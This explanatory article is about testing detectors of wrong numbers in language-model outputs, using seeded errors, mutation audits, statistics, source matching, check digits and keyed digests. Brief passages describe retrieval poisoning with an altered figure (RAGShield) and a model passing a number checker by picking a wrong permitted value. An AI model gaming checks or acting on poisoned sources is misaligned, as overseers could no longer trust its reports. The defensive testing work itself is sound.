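A wrong intermediate step does not always ruin the answer. Sun and colleagues found that models that wrote out their reasoning were more resistant to faults than models that gave only an answer. Computational faults during the reasoning barely changed the share of correct final answers, because the models could often recover. In one of the study's examples, however, a plus sign became a minus sign in the second step of a solution, and the error carried through to the final answer.

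Huang and colleagues measured accuracy without separating distorted outputs from subtly wrong ones, so their results give little indication of how common each kind was. Averaged over the three models, the largest accuracy losses were about 4 percentage points on multiple-choice tasks and 5 on mathematics and programming. Multiple-choice answers follow a fixed format ending in a letter, and a wrong letter fits that format as well as the right one.

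They also tested a check that generates the first token twice and compares the two versions. It caught 82.2% of the computational faults that reduced accuracy, and the first token took only 3.37% longer to appear. But the models always chose the most probable token, so a model that made an ordinary mistake would repeat it, and the check would accept it because the two versions matched. A check that catches most hardware faults can therefore miss all of the model's own errors, and so can a check that catches most truncated outputs.

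### When a truncated output stays well-formed

Truncation tests are still worth running. Models sometimes stop partway through an output, often because they reach a length limit, and language models acting as judges can miss even a visible cut. The test shows whether a system fails safely, by rejecting the output, asking for it again or alerting someone.

*When your LLM pipeline silently returns zero* (2026), a developer's blog post, describes a system that did none of these things. Loud Camel, a tool that helps academics promote their research, used a model to score a couple of dozen items for relevance. The model reached its length limit in the middle of a string, so the parser fell back on a repair routine that collected names and values from any level of the broken JSON into one flat object. The object was valid but had the wrong field names, so the next part of the software gave every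 item a default score of zero.

The user received an empty report, which looked like a week with no good matches. Over the next three days, the same kind of failure appeared at two other points in the system, again with no alarm. A test that cut off the model's response and followed it through the whole system could have exposed the problem, but testing an ordinary parser without the repair routine would have given a perfect score.

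The developer suggests two easy defences. The repair routine should return either nothing or only the complete part of the data, without moving inner fields to the outer level. Before filling in any zeros, the receiving software should check that the data contains the expected request identifiers and log a warning if it does not.

A simpler repair routine can also produce wrong numbers. Suppose it only adds missing brackets and braces, and the schema requires all five top-level fields of the example invoice. After most of the 222 possible cuts, the repaired invoice still fails to parse or lacks a field. But if the cut falls inside the last number, the total can become 1, 15, 155 or 155.3, and the record passes both checks. Only four cuts do this, so a test with 50 random cuts has about a 40% chance of missing all four. A tester who knows that the system repairs JSON should cut inside numbers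 on purpose.

Some formats have no closing mark, so a cut can leave them valid without any repair. A table can lose its last rows and still be a valid table, as when the flight-search agent showed 55 of 74 flights. The same can happen to a program, for example in this Python code for the invoice total:

```python
total = sum(q * p for q, p in lines)
total = total * 1.20
total = round(total, 2)
```

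If the output stops after the first line, the program still runs, but the total is 129.45 because the code never adds the tax. Stopping after `total * 1` in the second line gives the same result. Many other cuts, such as one inside the parentheses on the first line, cause a syntax error. A truncation test for code should therefore include cuts between complete statements, and run the shortened program to see whether any check detects the wrong result.

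When truncation leaves a well-formed output with a wrong number, the tester should count the result as a value error. Grouping it with other truncations would mix errors that a parser always rejects with errors that it never rejects, so the group's detection rate would depend largely on where the cuts fell.

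## Testing with deliberately inserted wrong values

A tester needs outputs that contain wrong numbers to find out whether a detector catches them. Somebody has to find natural errors first, and people tend to find the ones that are easy to notice. Seeded errors, which are deliberately inserted, avoid this problem because the tester already knows where they are.

### The procedure

For the invoice records, a test could run as follows:

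1. Collect correct outputs, for example 500 records that a bookkeeper has compared with the paper invoices.
2. Choose one number in each record at random, and note its position and true value.
3. Change that number by a written rule, such as "swap two neighbouring digits".
4. Run the parser and the schema on the changed copy to confirm that it is still well-formed. If the output is a program, compile and run it.
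5. Confirm that the new value is wrong, meaning that it differs from the true value by more than the *tolerance*, the largest deviation that the check should still accept.
6. Give the detector both the clean copy and the changed copy, in random order and without labels.
7. Record the two verdicts as a pair.

The clean copies are necessary because a detector could catch every wrong invoice by rejecting all invoices. Each pair has one of four outcomes. The last column gives made-up counts for 100 pairs.

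| Clean copy | Changed copy | Interpretation | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| accepts | rejects | The detector responded to the change | 55 |
| accepts | accepts | The detector missed the error | 30 |
| rejects | rejects | The detector may be objecting to something else | 12 |
| rejects | accepts | The verdicts are unstable, or the change removed whatever the detector objected to | 3 |

The detection rate here is 67% and the false alarm rate is 15%. But 12 of the 67 detections are doubtful, because the detector also rejected the correct version of the same record. If the detector reports which number it flagged, the tester can count only the rejections that flag the inserted wrong value.

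### Choosing the changes

The table lists seven useful changes, with an example of each from the invoice.

| Change | Example | A slip that it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| One digit | total 155.34 → 155.84 | miscopying a digit |
| Two digits transposed | total 155.34 → 153.54 | copying digits in the wrong order |
| Plus or minus one | quantity 12 → 13 | miscounting |
| Sign | tax 25.89 → −25.89 | treating a charge as a refund |
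| Factor of ten | unit price 4.50 → 45.00 | misplacing the decimal point |
| Unit | tax rate 0.20 → 20 | writing a percentage where the field needs a fraction |
| Swap with another number in the source | quantity 12 → 3 | reading the wrong row |

Step 4 may eliminate some of these changes. For example, if the schema forbids negative amounts, it rejects the sign change, so that change can't test whether anything else would catch the error.

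*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) made small changes to mathematics solutions to test a judge model that marks them. A script changed a number by one or two, swapped two of its digits or replaced a single digit. For each of 720 solutions, the test included an unedited control and four changed copies, each with a different type of error, for a total of 3,600 texts.

Testers can also base their changes on mistakes that models make. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), researchers inspected two small models' errors in four-digit multiplication and wrote rules to imitate them. One rule creates or removes a carry by changing a column's sum from 9 to 10 or from 10 to 9. In 47 + 52, for example, the right-hand column adds up to 9, and changing this to 10 turns the answer from 99 into 100. The researchers then used one of the two models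 to adjust how often each rule applied. The inserted errors may still differ from natural ones.

#### Size, position and consistency

The same kind of change can produce errors of very different sizes. Raising one digit of 155.34 by one adds 100 if it is the first digit and 0.01 if it is the last. A tester who wants to know how error size affects detection has to set the size directly. *FinVerBench* (2026), a benchmark for checking financial statements, does this by changing one line item by a set percentage of its absolute value, upwards or downwards at random. A 5% error in an expense of −200 gives −210 or −190. The procedure skips fields that contain zero, because any percentage of zero is zero.

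An error's size where it occurs can also differ from its effect on the final result. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, counts a value as a sign error only if its magnitude is right and its sign is wrong. In one solution, the model wrote +120 instead of −120 for one term of a sum, which added 240 to the result and turned 83 into 323. Both sizes are worth recording because a reviewer who sees only the final answer has a different task from one who sees every step.

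The position of an inserted error matters because a reader may check some places more carefully than others. The script in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* placed its intermediate errors between 40% and 70% of the way through a solution, so that the judge couldn't find them by looking at only the first or last step. It also avoided changing numbers that appeared in the question, because a judge could have caught those changes by comparing the two texts.

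To seed a consistent error, the tester changes a number and recalculates everything that depends on it, as in copy D. This counts as one seeded error, however many numbers change. Replacing the same number wherever it appears is easier but can leave a contradiction. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* used this replacement method for wrong final answers. If a solution contains 7 × 8 = 56, replacing every 56 with 54 keeps the answer the same throughout the text, but a checker that redoes the multiplication can still find the error.

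A full test has one cell for each combination of change, field and version. Applying the seven changes to quantities, unit prices and tax rates, in isolated and consistent versions, gives 42 cells, or 2,100 changed copies at 50 records per cell. Some changes only work on certain records. For example, a one-digit quantity has no digits to transpose. The tester should report the detection rate and number of trials for each cell.

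### What can spoil the test

#### Changes that leave the answer correct

A rule meant to insert a wrong value can leave the value unchanged. Swapping the two 5s in 155.34 gives the same number, and rewriting 0.20 as 0.2 changes only the text. One rule in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* adds a random whole number from −10 to 10. That range includes zero, so about one draw in 21 would leave the answer correct unless the code excludes zero.

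In programs, it is harder to notice when an inserted change leaves the result correct. If a tester changes a program's tax rate from 0.20 to 0.200001, the constant is wrong, but the example invoice still comes to 155.34 after rounding. A detector that accepts this result is correct, but the test would record a miss. The tester should therefore compare values instead of text and, for a program, compare the results on many inputs.

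#### Traces of editing

A detector may pick up signs that a record was edited without recognizing that a number is wrong. Raising the subtotal of 129.45 by 3% gives 133.3335, which has four decimal places in a record where every other amount has two. The stored data in *FinVerBench* has this problem because it can keep the full precision of each changed value. For its tests of language models, *FinVerBench* therefore adds a version that rounds the new value to the precision of the rest of the statement, typically thousands or millions of dollars. It also chooses at random whether to raise or lower a value, because if every error were an increase, a model could learn to flag larger numbers.

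Edits to reasoning traces are harder to control when a language model makes them. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) examines how well small models can follow the written reasoning of larger ones. In one experiment, small models judged whether a piece of reasoning was correct. To make incorrect examples, the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to insert one subtle error into correct reasoning and carry it through to the final answer. The mathematics prompt gave the example of a shopper who buys four apples at $2 each and two oranges at $3 each. In the edited version, the two oranges cost $5 together, which makes the total $13 instead of $14.

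Roytburg and colleagues kept an edited text only if it passed three filters:

- Its length was within 15% of the original's.
- It contained no wording such as "error", "incorrect" or "I made a mistake".
- Its final answer differed from the correct one.

Of the edited texts, 96.6% passed the length filter for law-school logic questions, but only 68.2% did for competition mathematics and 54.6% for graduate-level science. Gemini sometimes had to restructure a long derivation to carry the error through. The pass rate also depended on which model had written the reasoning. In mathematics, it was 98% for DeepSeek-R1 and 44% for Gemma 3 12B. Such an uneven filter can leave different models with different sets of problems, which makes the models harder to compare.

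The filters don't show that Gemini changed only one thing, and the researchers acknowledge that its edits may have left other traces. To check for this, one can have the same model rewrite some texts without adding an error. If the detector also rejects many of these, it is probably reacting to the rewriting. A script that replaces one digit with another avoids most of the problem, because the rest of the text stays the same.

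#### Errors that never reach the detector

Suppose the tester changes an invoice's total, but the accounting software recalculates the total before running the check. The detector then receives a correct record and accepts it, but the test counts this as a miss. The same happens if the software loads a saved copy of the clean record.

A check can also run without examining anything. Hill (2026), in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, describes a program that compares published figures with the data behind them. In one case, it recomputed the figures from an empty file, found no disagreement and reported a pass. Hill then deleted the program's 112 refusal statements, the lines of code that reject a file, one at a time. For 75 of them, every existing test still passed, so the tests had never shown that those refusals worked. Hill measured only one program, which he had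 written himself, so the proportion may be very different elsewhere.

The tester can log the value that the detector receives and, before the real test, send an absurd total such as 999,999.99 through the same route. If the detector accepts that total, the tester should look for a fault in the setup before drawing conclusions about smaller errors.

#### Faulty test material

The test items themselves may be useless. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes how this can happen. Ballı tested how well three models could tell a faithful answer about a Turkish text from a false one. DeepSeek, one of the three, wrote the answers. GLM, another, chose the faithful answer in about 64% of 500 cases, compared with 96% on a similar English test.

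The result looked reliable because it had appeared in a first test with 50 items and persisted with 500. When Gemini wrote the answers instead, GLM's score rose to 100%, which suggested that GLM had particular trouble with DeepSeek's writing.

In fact, DeepSeek had hardly written anything, because the software limited generated answers to five tokens, the same limit it used for the judges' single-letter verdicts. Ballı discovered this only by reading the raw items. Of the supposedly false answers, 81.0% began with a conversational phrase such as "Of course" and then broke off, 12.2% repeated the faithful answer word for word, and 6.8% were other fragments. After Ballı separated the two limits, the share of valid items rose from 0.0% to 98.8%, and GLM's score on DeepSeek's items rose from 61% in the comparison of the two writers to 100%.

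A larger sample could not have revealed the fault, because the extra items had the same defect. Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 raw items for each combination of model, language and prompt before calculating any statistics. If 30% of the items are faulty, reading 13 gives a 99% chance of seeing at least one faulty item. Rarer faults need more reading, because if 5% are faulty, reading 20 items gives only a 64% chance.

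Numerical changes made by a script are easier to check. Ballı had a script replace the first number in each of 50 Turkish sentences but skip some at random. Comparing each sentence with its original caught all 20 unchanged sentences and flagged none of the other 30. This comparison only shows that the text changed, so it would also accept the harmless change from 0.20 to 0.2.

### An audit of a verifier for scientific programs

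Software testers call a deliberate change to a program or its data a *mutation*. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) used mutations to test a verifier for 3,000 programming tasks. In each task, an AI agent sees some inputs and outputs of an existing program, often scientific software, and must write a new program that gives the same results on other inputs. The verifier runs the agent's program and compares its outputs with the original's.

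The verifier rejected all 28,808 invalid outputs that the researchers made and accepted all 7,065 outputs that it should have accepted. In part of the test, the researchers changed one number in each of 2,315 outputs by a multiple of the tolerance. The verifier accepted every deviation up to 0.99 times the tolerance and rejected every deviation of 1.01 times or more. Some tasks allow a relative deviation of 0.0001, which is about 0.016 on a total of 155.34.

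Other mutations resembled copy D. In 9,901 trials, the researchers replaced one input with a different value and reran the original program, which imitates a program that ignores one of its inputs. The outputs were well-formed and their numbers agreed with each other, but they were results for the wrong input. The verifier could reject them because it compared them with the correct output, so the result doesn't show how well a detector without reference values would do.

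The perfect score also doesn't estimate how well the verifier would catch new errors, because the researchers had used these trials to improve the verifier. They adjusted the tolerances for audio and geographical data and strengthened the comparison of three-dimensional shapes. The sharp boundary at the tolerance shows that the comparison follows its settings, but not that those settings suit each task.

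Li and colleagues then froze the verifier and ran a second audit on 100 tasks that they had not used to develop the new mutations. It produced a few mistakes:

| Outputs | Trials | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct data | 376 | 0 |
| Incorrect data | 752 | 2 |
| Correct 3D shapes | 24 | 6 |
| Incorrect 3D shapes | 48 | 1 |

Overall, the verifier accepted 3 of 800 invalid outputs and rejected 6 of 400 valid ones. The overall false alarm rate was therefore 1.5%, but it was 0% for data and 25% for shapes. In all six false alarms, the agent's output would have described the same surface with a different arrangement of small flat pieces. A user who works mainly with 3D models would see a false alarm rate much higher than 1.5%.

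The verifier accepted two incorrect data outputs, but both differed from the reference by a single unit and were within the tolerance, so it is debatable whether they were wrong. People who reviewed 200 of the cases without seeing the verifier's decisions disagreed with the intended label in four. A few labels can therefore be wrong even when errors are inserted carefully, and with a detector this accurate, those few can account for much of the apparent error rate.

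### An audit of multi-step computer workflows

In *CUA-Recovery* (2026), Hu, Li and colleagues studied AI agents that operate desktop applications. The agents' tasks have many steps, such as finding an amount in one application and using it in another. The researchers recorded the correct value at every step and wrote checks for the intermediate and final results. They then tested these checks without an agent, by changing an intermediate value and running the rest of the workflow with the changed value.

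A serious weakness of the original checks was that 76 of the 135 final checks for the source tasks used only values that the workflow had computed during the same run. On the invoice, such a check might require the total to equal the subtotal plus the tax. Copy D would pass this check even though its total of 203.94 is wrong.

Hu and colleagues therefore replaced the intermediate values in each check with correct values recorded as a reference, but still took the final result from the run under test. For the invoice, the check would now add 129.45 and 25.89 to get 155.34, and reject 203.94. They also compared the final outputs and stored data directly with the reference.

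One round of testing ran 17,857 mutations on 417 candidate workflows. Some changed amounts, but others changed dates, names or yes-or-no values.

| Result | Mutations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A check at a later step failed | 4,711 | 26.4% |
| The final check failed | 823 | 4.6% |
| The comparison with the reference found a difference | 6,394 | 35.8% |
| Nothing reacted ("silent") | 5,929 | 33.2% |

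The last row counts a third of the mutations as silent, meaning that the final outputs and the stored data still matched the reference. This doesn't show that a third of wrong results escaped detection, because in many of these cases the wrong value may have made no difference to the result. For example, if a workflow checks only whether an invoice exceeds 100, changing the total from 155.34 to 153.54 gives the same answer. Other silent mutations may have affected something that the comparison didn't cover, and the published counts don't separate the two cases.

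The 66.8% detection rate also doesn't apply to ordinary use, because more than half of the catches came from direct comparison with the reference, which a company doesn't have when it runs a new task. The written checks caught 31.0%, and they also relied on reference values. Without the fixed values and the direct comparison, the typical workflow caught none of its mutations, and only 3 of the 417 workflows caught at least half. Hu and colleagues removed both together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

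### How certain the rates are

For a rate from a small cell, the *Wilson interval* gives a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. If a detector is right in x of n trials, and p = x/n, the two ends of the interval are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Li and colleagues' verifier correctly accepted 18 of 24 valid 3D shapes, so p is 0.75 and z²/n is 0.160. The middle of the interval is (0.75 + 0.080)/1.160, or 0.7155, and the part after the ± sign comes to 0.1645 after the same division. The interval therefore runs from 55.1% to 88.0%. In other words, the false alarm rate for shapes could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 45%.

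The more familiar formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), fails when a detector makes no mistakes, because the interval then has zero width. For 24 correct verdicts out of 24, it would run from 100% to 100%. The lower end of the Wilson interval for a detector with no mistakes is n/(n + z²), which is 86.2% for 24 trials and 99.0% for the 376 trials with correct data.

Comparing two detectors calls for a different method if both have seen the same records. Suppose detectors A and B each examine the same 100 changed invoices:

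| | B rejects | B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **A rejects** | 45 | 15 |
| **A accepts** | 5 | 35 |

Detector A catches 60 errors and detector B catches 50. The 45 errors that both caught and the 35 that both missed don't help to decide which is better, so *McNemar's test* uses only the 20 that one detector caught and the other missed, 15 caught by A and 5 by B. If the detectors were equally good, each of these 20 would be as likely to favour B as A. A split at least as uneven as 15 to 5, in either direction, would then occur about 4.1% of the time, which is fairly good evidence that A catches more.

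When there are many disagreements, a tester can use the approximation (b − c)²/(b + c), where b and c are the two counts. Here it is 10²/20, or 5.0, and values above 3.84 correspond to a probability below 5%. An analysis that treated the two sets of verdicts as coming from different invoices would give a probability of about 16% that a difference this large arose by chance. It would miss A's advantage because it doesn't account for some invoices being hard for both detectors.

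The tester should run the same comparison on the clean copies, since A may catch more errors only because it rejects more of everything. McNemar's test can also show whether a single detector responds to the changes at all. It then compares the number of pairs in which the detector rejected only the changed copy with the number in which it rejected only the clean one, 55 and 3 in the first example. No result is convincing when there are very few disagreements, since even a 5 to 0 split in either direction has a 6.25% probability of occurring by chance.

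Both methods assume that the trials are independent. Ten changed copies of one invoice are not ten independent trials, because a detector that misreads that invoice's layout may get all of them wrong. Li and colleagues' second audit has 1,200 trials but only 100 tasks, so its uncertainty is probably larger than the published intervals indicate. The simplest remedy is to use each record only once per cell. If correct records are scarce, the tester can repeatedly draw records at random, each with all its changed copies, and recalculate the rate each time to see how much it varies.

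## Checks by source, recomputation and redundancy

Ordinary software can catch many wrong numbers without a person or a language model judging them. It can look up each number in the source, redo the arithmetic, or use extra information such as a check digit. Each check needs different information and misses different errors.

The table shows their results on two of the damaged invoices. Copy C has a total of 153.54 instead of 155.34. Copy D has a first quantity of 21 instead of 12, and its subtotal, tax and total are calculated from that wrong quantity. The table assumes that all the figures are on the paper invoice, and that the sender computed the digit sums, check digits and digest from the correct figures.

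| Check | What it needs besides the output | Copy C | Copy D | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source matching | The source | rejects | rejects | A number from the wrong row, if the check ignores rows |
| Recomputation | The formulas | rejects | accepts | A wrong input carried through the calculation |
| Digit sum modulo 9 | Digit sums from the sender | accepts | accepts | Any transposition |
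| Luhn check digit | Check digits from the sender | rejects | rejects | A swap of digits two places apart |
| Digest | A digest from the sender | rejects | rejects | An error the sender made before computing it |
| Second model | The source | depends | depends | A mistake that both models make |
| Inference verification | The model's weights and settings | accepts | accepts | Any mistake of the model's own |

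### Matching numbers with the source

Source matching means looking up each of the output's numbers in the source. In *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, a checking model is instructed to determine whether the value exists in the table and whether the output uses it for the right entity, row or column. If the source is a database table, ordinary software can do both checks.

The first question is enough to reject copies C and D, because neither 153.54 nor 21 appears on the paper invoice. But a wrong number can easily pass by accident. Real invoices also contain dates and order numbers, so a wrong 21 would pass if the invoice were dated 21 March. If the model copies the quantity 3 from the second line into the first, the check accepts it because 3 appears on the invoice.

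The software can catch the wrong row only if it has the first line's correct quantity, 12. A database can supply that value, but if the source is a scanned invoice, somebody has to read the line again.

If the paper invoice has no subtotal, source matching would reject the correct 129.45, so the software should recompute calculated numbers instead. Source matching also misses omissions, because an invoice line missing from the output leaves no number to look up. Searching the output for every number in the source catches them, and Haque and colleagues' transcription test worked this way.

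Even a number with a citation has to be checked against the cited source. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025), which proposes a protocol for verifying numbers in model answers, notes that a fabricated value can appear next to a credible reference.

#### A test on credit card recommendations

Gupta (2026), in *VERITYGATE*, tested source matching on explanations of credit card recommendations. An optimisation program chose the best cards for a customer's spending, and a language model had to explain the choice and list the numbers it used for each claim. The checker accepted a listed number only if it exactly matched the text of a permitted number.

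In 150 explanations per model, the checker flagged 388 number errors for GPT-4o-mini, 182 for Llama 3.3 70B and none for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These counts include harmless differences in format, such as 2400.0 for 2400.00, so they overstate how often the values were wrong. In a small study, all three human raters accepted the values in four items that the checker had rejected mainly because of such differences. Comparing the values as numbers instead of text would prevent these false alarms.

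The checker can also accept wrong numbers. It uses one list of permitted numbers for the whole recommendation, so it would accept one card's annual fee as another's. It always permits the whole numbers from 0 to 3. It checks only the numbers that the model lists, so a wrong figure in the explanation passes if the model doesn't list it. Searching the explanation for digits would catch most of these omissions.

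When a claim failed, Gupta's system could return it to the model with the error message for revision. One such pass reduced GPT-4o-mini's number errors from 388 to 97. Some of the new numbers may still have been wrong, because a model with access to the list of permitted numbers can pass the check by using the wrong one.

### Valid numbers for the wrong item

Overlapping identifiers can make the wrong-row problem much worse. In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) studied an AI research assistant for a historical archive of 17,807 documents. The archive numbered its documents and page scans separately, using plain whole numbers for both. All but two of the document numbers were also valid scan numbers for unrelated items.

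If the assistant requested a scan but supplied a document number, the software nearly always returned an unrelated scan and reported success. In real use, the assistant cited a document number as a scan number, producing a valid-looking reference to the wrong item. Checking only that a scan number exists would miss 17,805 of the 17,807 possible mix-ups.

Jeffries asked three recent models for a scan number when the search result contained only a document number and a link. The correct answer was that the result contained no scan number. When the document number had no label, all 120 answers made a false or unsupported claim. Putting "doc:" in front of it only reduced this to 113 of 120.

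Jeffries concludes that software has to enforce the difference through types or validation. The scan tool could reject any number without a scan prefix, but a model might add the prefix itself. A safer design would require both numbers and check that the scan belongs to the document.

#### When the source is incomplete

Source matching can also accept a wrong number when the source is incomplete. In the same archive, a search for documents from 1920 returned at most 20 results and began with "Found 20 document(s)", although 4,772 documents matched. An answer that gave the archive's total for 1920 as 20 would agree with the search result.

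Jeffries tested ten searches of this kind and used two of them only to refine the grading. For the other eight, 74 of 120 answers claimed too much when the search result had its original wording, and none did when it stated the true total and warned that the list was incomplete. In tests of this and two similar kinds of omission, language models acting as verifiers accepted a false answer in all 90 trials with the original wording and rejected it in all 90 with the corrected wording. Jeffries chose cases with known defects, so the figures don't show how common such errors are.

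### Recomputation and balance rules

A balance rule checks whether numbers in the output agree with each other. For the invoice, the subtotal plus the tax must equal the total. This rule rejects copy C but accepts copy D. Redoing more of the arithmetic wouldn't reveal the error in copy D, because every calculation in it is correct for a quantity of 21.

A rule checks only the numbers in its equation. If the model had written 21 and left everything else unchanged, the rule for the total would still hold, and only multiplying quantities by prices would expose the error. Developers should list which rules involve each field, because recomputation can't catch errors in a field that appears in no rule, such as a delivery date.

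Rounding can cause false alarms. Suppose an invoice has three lines of 0.33 each and a tax rate of 20%. Rounding the tax on each line gives 0.07 three times, or 0.21, but calculating it on the subtotal of 0.99 gives 0.20. A check that requires an exact match would reject one of these amounts, although both follow common practice. Numerical programs that approximate their answers often have no exact calculation to repeat, so their developers use other methods, such as convergence tests.

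#### Recomputing numbers from prose

Before software can check numbers in prose, it must find the right ones. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a procedure that applies eleven kinds of check to scientific papers, including row and column totals, percentages that should add up to 100, and agreement between the abstract and the body. Two extractors each copy a number exactly as printed, together with a passage of at least eight consecutive words that contains it. A program keeps only the statements for which both extractors give the same passage, number and kind of check.

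Another AI agent then receives the passage and the kind of check, but not the number, and states the number it finds there. If its answer matches the withheld number, a Python program does the arithmetic without a language model.

These steps reduce false alarms, since a misread 129 would otherwise look like an error in the paper. They also lower the detection rate, because the procedure drops any real error that only one extractor finds. Like the invoice rules, the arithmetic check passes a table whose totals are calculated correctly from wrong data.

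### Testing a recomputation check

A recomputation check that never fails may not be working at all. Bogdan (2026), in *Atom Learning Model (ALM)*, tested this possibility on a system that generated mathematics exercises for two English secondary schools. A language model wrote each exercise as a template, with placeholders for the numbers and a formula for the answer, and other software chose the numbers and calculated the answer.

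One exercise asks for x in these equations:

3x + 6y = 57
4x − 2y = 16

The formula gives (57 × 2 + 16 × 6) / (3 × 2 + 4 × 6), which is 210/30, or 7. The system stores the formula and the numbers, so it can recalculate the answer later and compare it with the one shown to the pupil.

The comparison program could not compare 74 of the 6,648 exercises, mostly because of how the system had stored them. The other 6,574 all matched. Bogdan then corrupted every stored answer in those 6,574 and repeated the comparison, which caught 6,501 (98.9%). This test also exposed four bugs in the comparison program and a measurement that had produced a perfect but false result because it read the wrong field.

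Bogdan attributes 53 of the misses to 36 factorisation questions and 17 questions with a list as the answer. Answers to these questions have to satisfy a condition instead of matching one value, so a corrupted answer can still be correct. For instance, if a question asks for any factor of 12, changing the answer from 4 to 6 leaves it correct. Some of the 53 misses may therefore have been harmless changes.

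But 6,574 minus 6,501 is 73, so another 20 corruptions passed. The paper doesn't explain them and describes the 53 as if they were the only ones. The 20 are just 0.3% of the total, but they could be real failures of the check. Bogdan also doesn't describe how the corruption changed each answer, so the 98.9% can't be divided into rates for different types of error.

#### Repeating the same formula

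The comparison shows that pupils saw the number the formula gives, but it can't show that the formula is right. If the model had written the formula for y by mistake, the stored answer would be 6, and recalculating would give 6 again. Bogdan's team removed an earlier check because it evaluated the same expression that had produced the answer, so it could fail only if the infrastructure failed.

A better check would obtain the answer in a different way. In this exercise, the software chooses the solution, x = 7 and y = 6, before it builds the equations. Comparing the formula's result with the original 7 would catch a formula that solves for the wrong unknown. Similarly, if an invoice program uses the wrong tax rate, 0.21, a checker that imports that rate will confirm every total, so the checker should take the rate from a separate, trusted source.

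### Check digits

Some systems send extra digits, called check digits, with a number so that the recipient can detect copying errors. They only catch errors that occur after the sender computes them. If a model misreads 12 as 21 and the software then computes a check digit from 21, the check digit will match and the recipient won't detect the error.

A simple check is to add up a number's digits and take the remainder after dividing by 9. The number itself leaves the same remainder, because every power of ten leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 9. The total of 15534 cents has a digit sum of 18 and a remainder of 0. Copy C's 15354 has the same digits in a different order, so its remainder is also 0 and the check misses the error.

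It also misses every wrong number in copy D. Changing the quantity from 12 to 21 adds 9 items, which raises the subtotal by 4,050 cents, the tax by 810 and the total by 4,860. All four increases are multiples of 9, so the remainders stay the same. The method catches any change to a single digit, unless a 0 becomes a 9 or a 9 becomes a 0.

#### The Luhn check digit

The Luhn method, which payment card numbers use, catches more errors because it treats neighbouring digits differently. To compute the check digit:

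1. Start with the number's last digit and double every second digit, moving left.
2. Subtract 9 from any doubled value above 9.
3. Add up all the resulting values and the digits that were not doubled.
4. Choose the check digit that brings the sum to a multiple of 10.

For 15534, the values from right to left are 8, 3, 1, 5 and 2, which add up to 19, so the check digit is 1. For copy C's 15354, the values are 8, 5, 6, 5 and 2, which add up to 26. Adding the original check digit gives 27, so the software rejects the total. The quantity 12 has a check digit of 5. Changing 12 to 21 gives a sum of 9, including the check digit, so the software would also reject copy D.

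The next table shows why the method works. Each value in the last row is the value in the second row minus the digit in the first, plus 10 if the difference is negative.

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value after doubling | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Difference | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 0 |

Each digit has a different value after doubling, so changing any one digit changes the last digit of the sum. Swapping two neighbours changes the sum by the difference between their entries in the last row. Only 0 and 9 have the same entry, so the method catches every swap of two different neighbouring digits except those between 09 and 90.

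The Luhn algorithm misses swaps between digits two places apart, because it doubles either both or neither. Changing 155.34 to 154.35, for example, leaves the sum at 19. An unrelated number has about a one in ten chance of matching the check digit. The greater obstacle for invoices is that suppliers don't normally print check digits next to quantities and totals. The method is more useful for account numbers and other identifiers that already include them.

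### Digests and deliberate tampering

A digest applies the same idea to a whole record. A function such as SHA-256 turns data of any length into a string of 256 bits. Changing even one digit almost certainly produces a different string. If the sender computes a digest of the correct invoice data, the recipient can compute another from the copy and reject both C and D when the digests differ.

Digests match only when the data have exactly the same form, so 4.5 and 4.50 produce different digests. Systems therefore convert records to a standard form before computing the digest, as Gupta's checker does with its evidence. That digest identifies the evidence but doesn't check the explanation the model writes from it. A digest of a scanned image also can't confirm a JSON record, because the two are different data even when every number is right. Software that already has the correct record can compare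 the values directly.

#### Attackers can choose what passes

A check that catches most accidental errors may not stop an attacker. A random replacement number passes the Luhn test about one time in ten, but an attacker can compute a new check digit and pass every time. An ordinary digest has the same weakness, because anyone can run SHA-256. An attacker who can change both an invoice and its digest can replace the total and compute a matching digest.

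Protecting against this requires storing the digest where the attacker can't change it, or using a keyed digest. HMAC, the most common type, combines the data with a secret key, so an attacker without the key can't compute a valid digest for the changed invoice. Any model or agent that might alter the data must not have access to the key. The digest should also cover the invoice number and date, so that the recipient can notice if someone substitutes an older invoice along with its valid digest.

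A keyed digest shows only that the data hasn't changed since someone with the key computed it. If a clerk mistakenly enters 21 before then, the wrong quantity still gets a valid digest. A 2026 system by Basu, which checks agents' claims against signed receipts from their tools, has a similar limit. Jeffries points out that a receipt remains valid even when the data behind it is wrong.

Attackers can also change the source before a model reads it. *RAGShield* (2026) considers government information systems where an attacker has planted a passage with an altered figure, such as $15,500 instead of $15,000. The passage might explain the difference as a 2026 adjustment. Checking an output against that passage would accept $15,500. *RAGShield* extracts the figure and compares it with a separate registry, so the false explanation doesn't affect the result. This works only if the registry contains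 the correct figure and the attacker can't alter it too.

### Repeating the work independently

A company can also have two models read the same invoice and reject the record when their outputs differ. This helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

Suppose two models each misread 2% of quantities. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only 0.04% of quantities, and even then they may give different wrong numbers. Comparing them would catch at least 98% of the first model's errors. But suppose most errors come from poor scans, and both models write the same wrong number for 1.5% of quantities. The comparison would miss those errors and catch only the first model's errors on the other 0.5% of quantities, which are 25% of its errors.

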